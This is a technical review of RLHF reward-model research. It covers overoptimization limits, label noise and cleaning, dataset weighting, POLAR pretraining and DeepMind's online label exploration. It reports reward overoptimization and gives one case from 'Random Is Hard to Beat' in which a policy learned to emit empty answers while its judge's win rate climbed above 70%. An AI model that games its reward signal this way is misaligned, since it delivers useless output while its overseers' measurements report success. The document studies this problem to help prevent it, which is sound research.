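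Coste and colleagues trained several reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The one with the highest loss on unseen comparisons didn't overoptimize under best-of-N, while others with lower losses did. This counts against Gao and colleagues' earlier suggestion, based on what they called weak evidence, that two reward models with equal loss would be equally robust to optimization.

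### A limit from the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues had no formula for data, so Aouad and colleagues approached the question from theory. They assume a fixed set of possible answers, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is usable for a given prompt with probability p.

The starting policy knows nothing about rewards, so it earns μ on average. The trained policy has seen M comparisons and may choose differently, provided its KL divergence from the starting policy averages no more than K nats. Its gain over μ can then be at most

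σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof derives one limit from K and another from M, and the smaller of the two applies.

The limit from K rests on the fact that the starting policy chooses without regard to reward. For any positive number t, the average of e^(t(R − μ)) under that policy is therefore at most e^(t²σ²/2), a standard property of bell curves. A general inequality then covers the move to the trained policy. If two policies are K nats apart, the average of any quantity f under the new one is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Setting f = t(R − μ) and dividing by t gives

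gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This bound holds for every t and is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where its two terms are equal and add up to σ√(2K).

M limits the policy's reward because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers. The data contains no information about any other answer, so choosing an unlabeled one earns μ on average. Even with the exact reward of every labeled answer, the policy could do no better than choose the best usable one. On average, at most 2pM labeled answers are usable.

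Let Z be the amount by which the best of them exceeds μ, or zero if none does. Then e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over the usable labeled answers, and its average is at most (1 + 2pM)e^(t²σ²/2). Because the exponential function curves upward, e raised to t times the average of Z can't exceed the average of e^(tZ). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

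This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the limit is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The logarithm reflects how slowly the best of many random draws improves. The best of 10 draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.5σ above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5σ, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2σ. The limits for realistic datasets rise just as slowly:

| Comparisons | Limit if p = 1 | Limit if p = 0.01 |
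|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.5σ | 3.3σ |
| 100,000 | 4.9σ | 3.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4σ | 4.5σ |

With p = 1, increasing the number of labels a hundredfold raises the limit by about a fifth. But p = 1 assumes that every labeled answer is usable for every prompt, which is a very generous assumption. Only the product pM enters the formula, so a million comparisons of which 1% are relevant to a prompt have the same effect as 10,000 that are all relevant.

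Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can get near this limit with a suitable choice of comparisons. They take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair once, which reveals the full ranking. With 100,000 comparisons, they can rank 447 answers. The policy then draws a random group of about e^K usable answers from the ranked ones and picks the best. For large M and K, its gain comes within a factor of about √2 of the limit. Noisy labels lower the gain but don't change how it grows with M and K.

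The theory handles generalization poorly. Real reward models learn features such as accuracy or politeness and apply them to unlabeled answers. The theory assumes nothing is known about an unlabeled answer, so taken literally, it predicts no gain on new prompts whose answers don't appear in the data. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough stand-in for how well labels carry over between prompts, but they don't estimate it. The formula is therefore best seen as a guess about the shape of the curve that needs experimental testing.

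### From 600 to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model built on Meta's Llama, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from the Qwen3 family. Using two families makes the gold model and the proxies less likely to share quirks.

They took 1,000 prompts that people had typed into a public chatbot-comparison site, sampled 600 answers to each, and paired them off to get 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy by applying best-of-N to 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold gain at any N.

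They then fitted a straight line relating that gain to each of four functions of M. An R² of 1 would be a perfect fit:

| Proxy, labels and method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

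The results rule out gains that grow in proportion to the amount of data or its square root. They don't clearly separate √log M from log M. The two fit almost equally well for the smallest proxy, and log M fits slightly better when that proxy's labels are noisy. √log M fits better by a statistically significant margin under both methods only for the two larger proxies with exact labels.

The near tie isn't surprising, because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, from 6.4 to 12.6, and over that range its square root is almost linear in log M. If the two curves agree at both ends, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise.

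The difference between the two curves hardly matters for planning. Extended to 30 million comparisons, a hundred times the largest dataset, the log M curve would predict only about 10% more improvement over the 600-comparison model than the √log M curve. On the √log M curve, half of the total rise up to 300,000 comparisons comes from the first 10,000 or so.

For the noisy runs, the gold model's scores set the probability of each label, so pairs with similar scores were often mislabeled. This changed 33.6% of the labels, and the gain still followed roughly the same curve. But noise in real labels can do more harm than these errors, which are independent of one another and mostly affect answers of similar quality.

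The lower end of the curve is hard to interpret because the size of the dataset also determined the number of training steps. The proxies processed 600 comparisons per step and saw each comparison once, so the smallest dataset allowed one step and the largest allowed 500. Unlike the work of Gao and colleagues, this experiment doesn't separate the effect of more data from that of more steps.

The team also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts with about 300 comparisons each, so 600 comparisons covered just two prompts. That probably matters, because Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found in *Does RLHF Scale?* that, for the same total number of solutions to math problems, training reward models on more problems with fewer solutions each consistently gave better results. A typical human dataset of 100,000 comparisons covers far more prompts than the 333 or so that Aouad and colleagues needed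 to reach that size, so it may well be more useful.

### How far to optimize with a given dataset

According to the theory, the KL budget K should grow with log(pM), so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats. A smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. For 100,000 comparisons and p = 1, the theory puts the useful budget roughly between 6 and 12 nats.

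Those numbers shouldn't be used as targets for PPO, because Aouad and colleagues never trained a policy. Besides best-of-N, they tested only a reweighting method, which takes 8,192 answers from the original model and gives more weight to those with high proxy scores. This approximates the result PPO would reach if it optimized its penalized objective perfectly but could choose only among answers the original model had already written. PPO can drift towards text the original model would almost never produce, and Gao and colleagues expect a reward model to make its worst errors on such text.

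Gao and colleagues also found that PPO needs far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. Their explanation is that best-of-N searches close to the original model, whereas each PPO step starts from the policy the previous step produced, so the divergence accumulates. They conclude that KL shouldn't be used to compare optimization methods. The two methods looked much more alike when measured against the proxy's score rather than KL, and PPO eventually peaked at a slightly higher gold reward.

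Both studies calculate the best-of-N divergence as log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives about 8 nats for N = 8,192. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is an upper bound. If a model can give just two answers, each half the time, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large N is. The formula is accurate when the model rarely gives the same answer twice, as with long answers. The error can't affect the 2026 fits, which use the best gain at any N, but it could matter for a budget stated in nats.

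A good best-of-N result also doesn't guarantee a good PPO result. On math, science and coding problems, Hou and colleagues found that PPO produced much smaller gains than best-of-N did with the same reward models. With a 9-billion-parameter reward model and four sampled answers per prompt, PPO raised the policy's score on a set of competition math problems from 48.2 to 51.4. During longer runs, reward kept climbing while scores on most of the reasoning tests soon leveled off.

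Policy size seems to affect the stopping point less. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, though the larger policy improved less.

A developer running PPO therefore has no tested formula for calculating a stopping point from the number of comparisons. The practical approach is to have people or a separate reward model check the policy during training, and to stop before the gains level off.

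A developer could also collect new comparisons partway through training. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the effect of splitting the same total distance d into k rounds and training a fresh reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the gain increases by βd log k. In the earlier example with β = 0.30, four rounds would raise the gain at d = 10.3 from 3.1 to 7.4. The second round would add 2.1, the third 1.3 and the fourth 0.9.

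Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of PPO with a simulated judge, labeling 1,000 prompts per round. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, but for most methods the gains became smaller after the third, which fits the predicted diminishing returns. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round with every method they tried.

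Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest batch. It also gave the last reward model four times as much data as the first, so the improvement across rounds can't be attributed entirely to newer answers. Starting each round from the supervised model was safest, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization, even with a better reward model.

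## Open preference datasets: label quality against label count

A simulated judge is right by definition, so experiments with one can't show the effect of labeling mistakes. Real datasets contain many wrong labels, and developers of open reward models have chosen datasets of very different sizes. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 pairs of answers, the Skywork-Reward dataset has about 80,000, and the Skywork-Reward-V2 models were trained on tens of millions of pairs. Amazon used one of the V2 models for Rufus-Air.

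That thousandfold range is weak evidence of how much data is enough, because the base models, prompts, labelers and training methods changed along with the count. Experiments that hold some of these fixed are more useful.

### What a wrong label costs

If each label is wrong with probability e, regardless of what the answers contain, a reward model needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to learn a faint pattern equally well. That is 1.6 times as many if 10% are wrong, four times if 25% are wrong, and 25 times if 40% are wrong. If a correct label counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, errors lower the average label from 1 to 1 − 2e. This weakens the signal, while the scatter around it stays about the same, and averaging reduces scatter only with the square root of the number of labels.

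The same arithmetic can be used to decide whether to label a comparison more than once. If three people label each pair and the majority decides, an error rate of 25% falls to about 16%. The dataset then needs 2.1 times as many pairs as one with perfect labels, instead of four times as many. But each pair needs three labels, so the total is 6.3 labels for every one in the perfect dataset, compared with 4 when each pair is labeled once. Labeling new pairs once is therefore more efficient, which fits OpenAI's choice to collect mostly one label per comparison in its summary project.

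None of this holds for errors that labelers share. For example, the labelers of OpenAI's 2019 summaries preferred copied sentences, and neither majority votes nor more data would have removed that preference. How well a method cleans data therefore depends on how well it identifies wrong labels.

### HelpSteer2: few pairs, many ratings

Nvidia spent heavily on each pair of answers in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). More than 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users shared conversations. Nvidia discarded ChatGPT's replies and collected two new answers to each prompt from different sources. Its own models wrote 86% of the answers, the open model Mixtral wrote 8%, and people wrote 6%.

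About 1,000 annotators rated the answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each answer. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it, and Nvidia kept the three closest ratings. It then dropped prompts on which the annotators still differed by more than 2 points. Nvidia and its vendor discarded about half of all annotations. The remaining 10,681 pairs contain around 320,000 scores, so the dataset took much more human work than its pair count suggests.

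Annotators' agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Part of the increase came from better annotation, since Nvidia clarified its guidelines and the vendor removed unreliable annotators. Keeping the closest ratings also raised the figure, as it would have even if annotators had been no more careful.

To compare datasets, Wang and colleagues trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on each of four. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with one better and one worse answer:

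| Training data | Overall accuracy | Hard chat questions | Older preference test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% | 80.3% | 66.5% |
| Open Assistant | 79.1% | 59.2% | 66.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9% | 54.6% | 68.8% |
| HelpSteer (the first version) | 66.1% | 59.7% | 67.7% |

HelpSteer2 scored 15 points higher overall than HH-RLHF, which has over ten times as many pairs. But the overall score excludes the older test sets, where HelpSteer2 came last by a small margin. HH-RLHF led there, as expected, since reward models do well on test sets that resemble their training data. The benchmark's hard chat questions may suit HelpSteer2 for a similar reason, since both involve telling a good answer from a very good one.

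Nvidia credits part of the result to its training method. Its reward models predict all five ratings, so they can learn that an answer is long without rewarding it for length. The first HelpSteer had the same five ratings and still scored lowest, so the rating format can't fully explain the result. That dataset had only one annotator per answer, but its answers also came from a single weaker model and its prompts covered a narrower range of business tasks. The 23-point gap between the two versions therefore reflects better answers and more varied prompts as well as careful labeling. Nvidia also reused its HelpSteer2 training settings for the other datasets, which may have favored HelpSteer2.

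All these figures come from a benchmark. Nvidia ran PPO only against the HelpSteer2 reward model, so the runs can't show whether the other datasets would have produced worse policies. On MT Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, the score rose only from 7.96 after supervised fine-tuning to 8.13 after PPO. Scores on two other helpfulness tests changed by less than their margins of error, and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 60% to 56%. Nvidia suspects that accuracy fell because the PPO prompts included too few multiple-choice questions like those in TruthfulQA.

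### Ten reward models vote on each label

Having several people rate every answer is expensive, and it comes too late for a dataset that already exists. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues at Fudan University (2024) looked for bad labels in HH-RLHF without new human labeling. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders. For each comparison, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the score of the answer the labeler chose, then averaged this gap over the ten models. They call the average the preference strength.

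The strength was 9.2 for a pair in which one answer gave a singer's home address and the other was a refusal. It was 0.003 for a pair in which both answers were questions about what kind of running program the user wanted. For about a quarter of the training comparisons the strength was negative, meaning that the models on average gave a higher score to the answer the labeler had rejected, even though their training data included that label.

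The Fudan team checked the method by having GPT-4 relabel comparisons that the ten models had not trained on. The last column below applies the formula for independent errors and treats GPT-4's labels as the truth:

| Comparisons | GPT-4 agrees with the original label | Value relative to a perfect label |
|---|---|---|
| 500 with the highest strength | 95.6% | 0.83 |
| strength near zero | 54.4% | 0.01 |
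| 500 with the lowest strength | 16.4% | 0.45, if flipped |

A reward model can learn quite a lot from labels that are usually wrong, if someone knows to reverse them, but almost nothing from labels on pairs of nearly equal answers, whether or not they are reversed.

The training results fit this pattern. The team split the training comparisons into ten groups by strength and trained a new reward model on each. The two weakest groups produced models that did worse than guessing on unseen comparisons, and the next two produced models that were right about half the time. Models trained on the other six groups learned something useful, though the strongest group did not produce the best model. That model's training loss dropped quickly to zero while its loss on unseen data rose, probably because a model can get obvious comparisons right by using superficial cues.

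Wang and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **Removing labels.** When they built up the training set from the strongest comparisons and left out the apparently wrong ones, accuracy didn't decline as training went on. When they started from the weakest, it took a lot of good data to make up for the damage.
- **Flipping labels.** Reversing the labels in the two weakest groups turned harmful data into useful data.
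- **Softening labels.** Here the target for the chosen answer is a probability of 1 − α instead of 1. The loss is lowest when the score gap equals log((1 − α)/α), or 2.2 for α = 0.1, so the model gains nothing by becoming more certain. This helped with wrong labels and with the strongest group, but did almost nothing for near ties.

They also trained on the whole dataset with a margin based on preference strength, much as Meta had done for Llama 2 using labelers' own ratings. The ranking of the methods depended on whose labels the team used for testing. On HH-RLHF's original labels, ordinary training and the margin alone reached the highest accuracy. On GPT-4's labels, and on comparisons where GPT-4 and the original labelers agreed, flipping and softening gave steadier and generally better results. A model can therefore score higher on a noisy test set by learning the noise, and a developer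 who cleans only the training data might wrongly conclude that cleaning failed.

The Fudan team also trained policies with PPO, using 7-billion-parameter models and no KL penalty. Late in training, policies optimized against the uncorrected reward models diverged rapidly and erratically from their starting point. With flipped or softened labels, the divergence grew steadily. GPT-4 judged these policies clearly better on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, but the improvement was smaller on ordinary requests. The evaluation used about 100 prompts of each kind, and GPT-4 had also helped decide which labels were wrong, so any preference it shared with the reward models could inflate the result.

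The ten models can't detect an error that most labelers make, because all ten will have learned it. They may also mark a legitimate minority opinion as a mistake. The lesson about weak labels may not apply to better datasets. When OpenAI removed the labels its trained labelers felt unsure about, its reward model got worse.

MetaRM, another of the team's methods, is designed to make existing labels more useful as the policy changes. Before each update to the reward model, it temporarily adjusts the model's weights so that scores for the current policy's answers vary more. It then computes the usual loss on the old comparisons with the adjusted weights and uses the resulting gradient to update the original weights. This favors updates that fit the old labels and also help to separate the new answers. On helpfulness, human judges preferred the resulting policies to ordinary PPO by 67% to 5%,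 and the rest were ties. On summaries, they preferred them by 54% to 27%. The gains lasted for three rounds of PPO on conversation and four on summaries, then declined, so reusing old labels only delayed the need for new ones.

### Learning a weight for each comparison

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of trusted comparisons as an outside standard, which votes among models trained on the same labels lack. Its method, called dataweighting, gives every training comparison a weight and adjusts the weights to lower the reward model's loss on the trusted set.

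The training data came from Arena, a public site where people ask two chatbots the same question and vote for the better answer. After the team removed ties and longer conversations, 155,577 comparisons remained. The trusted set had 6,796 comparisons on science, mathematics and coding, with labels from annotators with relevant expertise or from checks of mathematical correctness. Another 6,796 served as the test. Training then worked as follows:

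1. Give every Arena comparison a weight of 1 and multiply its loss by that weight.
2. Train a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters for a short stretch, typically 5% to 10% of a full run.
3. Measure the model's loss on the trusted set, then differentiate back through every update in that stretch. For each comparison, this shows whether a slightly larger weight would have raised or lowered the trusted loss.
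4. Lower the weights of comparisons that raised the loss and increase those that reduced it, without letting any weight fall below zero.
5. Continue training with the new weights. At the end of a run, reset the reward model but keep the weights, and repeat for several runs.

In the main comparison, loss on the unseen science and coding comparisons ended at 0.578, 15% lower than with equal weights. In another experiment on the same data, it fell from 0.663 to 0.557. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693, so the reward model had learned very little about science and coding from 155,577 unweighted human votes. The drop to 0.557 corresponds to raising the probability of the correct label from 51.5% to 57.3%, a real improvement, though the model is still weak.

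The weighted model also used 6,796 expert labels that the unweighted one did not. For a fairer test, Driss and colleagues gave each method the same number of trusted comparisons, along with about 33,000 from Arena. At every budget, the best approach was to use 250 trusted comparisons to set the weights and train directly on the rest, so expert labels beyond the first few hundred were more useful as ordinary training data.

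Deleting comparisons worked less well than reweighting them. The team tested three methods that estimate how much each comparison helps and discard the least helpful. The most successful, TRAK, reached a loss of 0.619 when it removed 10% of the data. When it kept only 10%, the loss rose to 1.02, much worse than guessing. Another method, TracIn, had a loss of 1.74. In 81% of the comparisons TracIn kept, the user had preferred the shorter answer, against 40% in the full dataset, so the reward model may have learned to penalize length.

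Driss and colleagues also mixed in 10,000 comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or people trying to manipulate the results. These lowered performance most when there were few human comparisons to dilute them. Dataweighting gradually reduced their weights and, in almost every mixture, restored performance.

The weights can overfit the trusted set. When that set was 3,000 comparisons on expert-level Arena prompts, the first few adjustments to the weights improved results on unseen comparisons, but later ones made them worse. Computing the weights also takes a lot of compute, though a developer can reuse the work. The team used about 50,000 comparisons and the small reward model to learn a simple rule that predicts a comparison's weight from its text. The rule still helped when they applied it to the full Arena dataset and to reward models with up to 7 billion parameters. They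 tested every reward model on comparisons or rankings but never trained a policy, so it remains unknown whether lower loss here leads to better answers after PPO.

### Labels from other models

If developers paid several people to rate each answer, as Nvidia did, a dataset of 10 million pairs would need about 68 million sets of ratings. At that scale, developers have to rely on AI judgements for most labels.

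Driss and colleagues tested AI-generated labels by having Gemini 3 Flash judge the same Arena pairs. It picked the user's choice 68% of the time, which is within the range of agreement between people in the earlier human-labeled projects. Individually, Gemini's labels look about as good as a second person's.

With equal weights, 45,000 human labels produced a better reward model than 110,000 Gemini labels, and adding the Gemini labels to the human ones made the model worse. A plausible reason is that Gemini's biases are the same for every pair, whereas thousands of users have different biases that partly cancel out. Data weighting brought the Gemini-only model close to the human-only one, and the weighted mixture did best of all.

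This test measured how well the reward model predicted Arena users' votes on 547 comparisons, so it counted any disagreement with those votes as a mistake, even if Gemini's judgement was sounder. AI-made data looks better on RewardBench. In Nvidia's comparison, ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained with GPT-4-generated data, scored 90.8%, ahead of the 70-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2. But companies that sell AI models often forbid customers from using the output to build competing models, which is one reason Nvidia paid people instead.

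### POLAR: learning from who wrote the answer

Pretraining a reward model before it sees any human labels can also reduce the number it needs. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with POLAR, a method that trains a reward model to recognize whether two answers came from the same language model.

The idea comes from the formula for the policy that exactly maximizes PPO's objective, here called π*. Solving that formula for the reward gives

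r = β log(π*/π₀) + a constant for each prompt

so an answer's reward reflects how much more likely the ideal policy is to write it than the starting policy. A model that can tell policies apart has therefore learned part of what a reward model needs. It hasn't learned which policy people would prefer.

For pretraining, one language model writes two continuations of a text and another model writes a third. The reward model receives one of the first model's continuations as a reference and learns to score the other above the second model's. The loss is the usual one for comparisons, but nobody has to judge quality. The pretraining data contained 3.6 trillion tokens generated by 184 models and training checkpoints. People then ranked three answers to each prompt from a much smaller set. The reward model received the top answer as the reference and learned to score the second above the third.

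Dou and colleagues tested POLAR by training policies with PPO and measuring their average score on 20 benchmarks. The most informative experiment used the same human rankings throughout and added one ingredient at a time. The policy, InternLM3-8B, scored 56.49 before PPO:

| How the reward model was trained | 1.8B reward model | 7B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Human rankings only | 57.60 | 59.73 |
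| Human rankings and reference answers | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| The same, after POLAR pretraining | 62.60 | 63.18 |

Pretraining added 3.2 points with the small reward model and 2.4 with the large one. The small model with pretraining also beat the large model without it. The reward models without pretraining still predicted human preferences well, so most of the benefit would not have shown up in a preference test alone.

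In the same experiment, Skywork-Reward's models with 8 and 27 billion parameters raised the policy's score to 57.92 and 58.34. Both scores were lower than the one achieved with the 7-billion-parameter model trained only on the team's own rankings. This is one of the few direct tests of Skywork-Reward with PPO, but it can't isolate the effect of Skywork-Reward's dataset because the base models also differed, not just the labels.

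POLAR gets more from a given set of human rankings, but the experiment never reduced the number of rankings, so it doesn't show how many of them pretraining could replace. The method also needs a reference answer for every PPO prompt, written by people or a strong model. These references don't explain the gains by themselves, since imitating them directly left the InternLM3 policy at 56.44, no better than before. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the references make annotation more expensive, and they expect generating the pretraining data to cost considerably more than preparing ordinary text. An organization that already has the computing power may find this worthwhile. For a small team, downloading the finished reward model makes more sense than repeating the process.

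### When to add labels and when to fix them

The argument for more labels is good when errors are mostly independent, because the noise then averages out. New pairs also add prompts and kinds of answers that rechecking old pairs can't. Heavy filtering can do more harm than leaving the noise in, as the deletion experiments on Arena data show. A large mixed dataset may also contain examples for a use nobody planned. Arena's voters weren't trying to train a science and coding model, but reweighting made their votes much more useful for training one.

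Cleaning labels matters more when their errors are in the same direction. Driss and colleagues prove this for a simplified linear model in which half the labels are right and the rest are off by a small amount δ that depends on an irrelevant feature. Training on all the labels and then fine-tuning on a few trusted examples leaves an error of at least a constant times δ², however large the dataset. Choosing the subset that does best on the trusted examples instead brings the error to zero as the dataset grows, even with only four trusted examples. The proof assumes a search through every possible subset, which no practical method can do.

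None of these teams compared policies trained on a large, rough dataset and a small, careful one that cost the same to label. A developer can run a cheaper check with a few hundred trusted comparisons drawn from the intended use. The developer trains reward models on a quarter, half and all of the available labels, then measures each model's accuracy on the trusted comparisons. If accuracy keeps rising, more labels of the same kind should help. If it levels off well below the rate at which careful people agree, the labels probably share a bias or come from the wrong kinds of prompts and answers, and buying more of them would be a waste.

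## Google DeepMind's online experiment: 20,000 labels against 200,000

The datasets in the last section were complete before anyone trained on them. A developer can instead collect labels during training, on answers from the current policy, and choose which pairs of answers to label. Anthropic and Meta collected labels on fresh answers in large batches. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the policy after every 64 labels and also chose which pairs to label. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their policy matched one trained on 200,000 labels collected in advance.

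This Google DeepMind experiment used no human labels and trained the policy with a variant of REINFORCE, not PPO, so the tenfold reduction in labels is indirect evidence about how many human labels PPO needs.

### One judge for labeling and scoring

The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned with SFT. The team drew 200,000 training prompts from an internal Google collection covering writing, coding, mathematics and other topics. Each prompt received one comparison, so the number of labels equals the number of prompts.

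The experiment simulated the labeler with a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human preferences. This model scored both answers and sampled the label with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula, as in the noisy runs by Aouad and colleagues.

The same judge measured the results. The win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the trained policy's answer to the SFT model's on 1,000 unseen prompts, so it would rise if training exploited a fault in the judge.

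In one run from *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter reward model both labeled the answers and scored the policy. The policy's average answer shrank from 206 characters to nothing, while its win rate rose above 70%. The DeepMind experiment is unlikely to have failed this way, because its judge was far stronger and the answers that Asghari and colleagues print are coherent. A subtler bias could still have inflated the win rate.

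### Four ways to collect the labels

Asghari and colleagues compared four procedures:

1. **Offline.** The SFT model writes both answers to every prompt. Once all the labels are in, the reward model trains on them, and the policy then trains against the finished reward model. The team saved the policy at regular intervals and kept the version with the highest win rate on a separate set of 1,000 prompts, which protected this baseline from overoptimization.
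2. **Periodic.** After every 400 batches of 64, or 25,600 labels, the team trained a new reward model on all the labels so far and a new policy from the SFT model. That policy wrote the next answers. Shorter intervals help, but each one requires another full round of training.
3. **Online.** The reward model and the policy both change slightly after every batch of 64 labels. The current policy writes sixteen answers to each prompt, and the judge compares two of them at random. The policy learns from that pair and from the two answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest. It then takes another step on 64 new prompts using only the reward model's scores.
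4. **Information-directed exploration.** This is the online procedure, except that an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty determines which two answers the judge compares.

All four use nearly the same rule to update the policy. For each pair of answers, the rule subtracts one half from the reward model's predicted probability that the first is better. A prediction of 80% gives the first answer a signal of +0.3 and the second −0.3, so the first becomes more probable and the second less. Unlike PPO, the rule has no value function and doesn't clip changes in probability.

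A penalty pulls the policy towards a moving average of its own recent weights instead of the frozen SFT model. Because the average follows the policy, the penalty limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it eventually moves.

### Choosing the pair that divides the ensemble

For exploration, the team added 100 small networks to the reward model. Each computes its own score from the reward model's internal representation of a prompt and answer. Together they increase the parameter count by well under 5%.

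Each score is the sum of the outputs of two networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained on the labels. Where there are plenty of relevant labels, the trained networks learn to offset the random ones, so the 100 scores converge. On unfamiliar answers, the differences between the random networks remain, and the spread of the scores shows how uncertain the reward still is.

Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, the procedure calculates 100 predicted preferences, one per network, and sends the judge the pair with the largest variance. If every network gives one answer a 50% chance of winning, the variance is zero because they all predict an even match. If half the networks give it a 10% chance and the other half 90%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and a label helps show which half is right.

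In one of the paper's examples, the task is to classify a comment about water-rich foods as positive or negative. The networks disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. They disagreed most about "positive" and "Neutral", a pair whose label would teach the reward model something about the task.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) instead treats near ties as the most informative pairs. The Bradley-Terry formula partly supports this. If an answer's chance of winning is p, the information a label provides about the score gap is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.09 when p is 90%. But labels on near ties can be close to random, as the Fudan team's check of HH-RLHF suggested. Choosing pairs for which the networks' predictions differ avoids those that all the networks score as close.

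The method builds on earlier work by the same group. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* that choosing comparisons by uncertainty greatly reduced the number needed, but they trained only the reward model and left the language model unchanged.

### What produced the tenfold saving

The offline procedure needed more than 200,000 labels to match the win rate that exploration reached with 20,000. Online training with randomly chosen pairs also did much better than offline training, so the choice of pairs accounts for only part of the reduction in labels.

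Newer answers don't explain all of the remaining saving. The online policy learned from the best and worst of sixteen answers, while the offline policy learned from random pairs. This extra training signal takes computing time but no additional labels, and an offline policy could use it too. Asghari and colleagues also refined each procedure by trial and error, which makes the comparison between complete methods fair but can't show how much of the saving comes from collecting labels during training. The comparison between online training and exploration is cleaner, because the two differ mainly in which pairs the judge labels.

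In online training with earlier methods, the win rate was known to rise for a number of batches and then collapse. Developers could go back to a version from before the collapse or delay the collapse with a lower learning rate. In DeepMind's tests, both remedies gave worse results than the team's own solution, which was to add a small positive number to every training signal. If that number were 0.05, signals of +0.3 and −0.3 would become +0.35 and −0.25. The team calls this an "affirmative nudge" and doesn't disclose its size.

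It isn't obvious why this works. In textbook REINFORCE, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average update, because the constant's effects across the policy's own answers cancel out. DeepMind's policy, however, chose each token from only the five most probable ones. Raising the probability of everything it sampled would therefore shift probability towards likely tokens and away from the thousands it never sampled, whereas lowering the probability of a bad answer can shift probability to something worse. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

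Hou and colleagues used a similar remedy when they trained policies without a value function. They multiplied negative rewards by a constant below 1, which made training more stable.

Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model. Their best version did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than online training with a reward model.

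### The projected thousandfold saving

The paper's most striking figure is a projection. With a million labels, exploration is supposed to match offline training with a billion. To get there, Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve of this form to each procedure's win rate w after n labels:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

Here a is the number of labels at which the fitted win rate is 50%, and b determines how quickly losses to the SFT model become rarer. The paper doesn't give the fitted values, but its two headline figures determine the ratio of the exponents.

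Let the subscripts e and o stand for exploration and offline training. The two win rates are equal when

(nₑ/aₑ)^bₑ = (nₒ/aₒ)^bₒ

so multiplying nₑ by some factor requires multiplying nₒ by that factor raised to the power bₑ/bₒ. Going from 20,000 to a million labels is a 50-fold increase for exploration. The matching offline number goes from 200,000 to a billion, a 5,000-fold increase. The ratio is therefore

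bₑ/bₒ = log 5,000 / log 50 ≈ 2.2

The projection thus assumes that exploration's exponent is about 2.2 times as large as offline training's and stays that way. If the saving at 20,000 labels is exactly tenfold, other ratios would give very different results at a million:

| Ratio of exponents | Offline labels needed to match 1 million | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 10 times |
| 1.5 | 71 million | 71 times |
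| 2 | 500 million | 500 times |
| 2.18 | 1 billion | 1,000 times |

The figures of one million and one billion labels are extrapolations that no run tested. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so a million labels is five times what it could supply, and a billion is 5,000 times.

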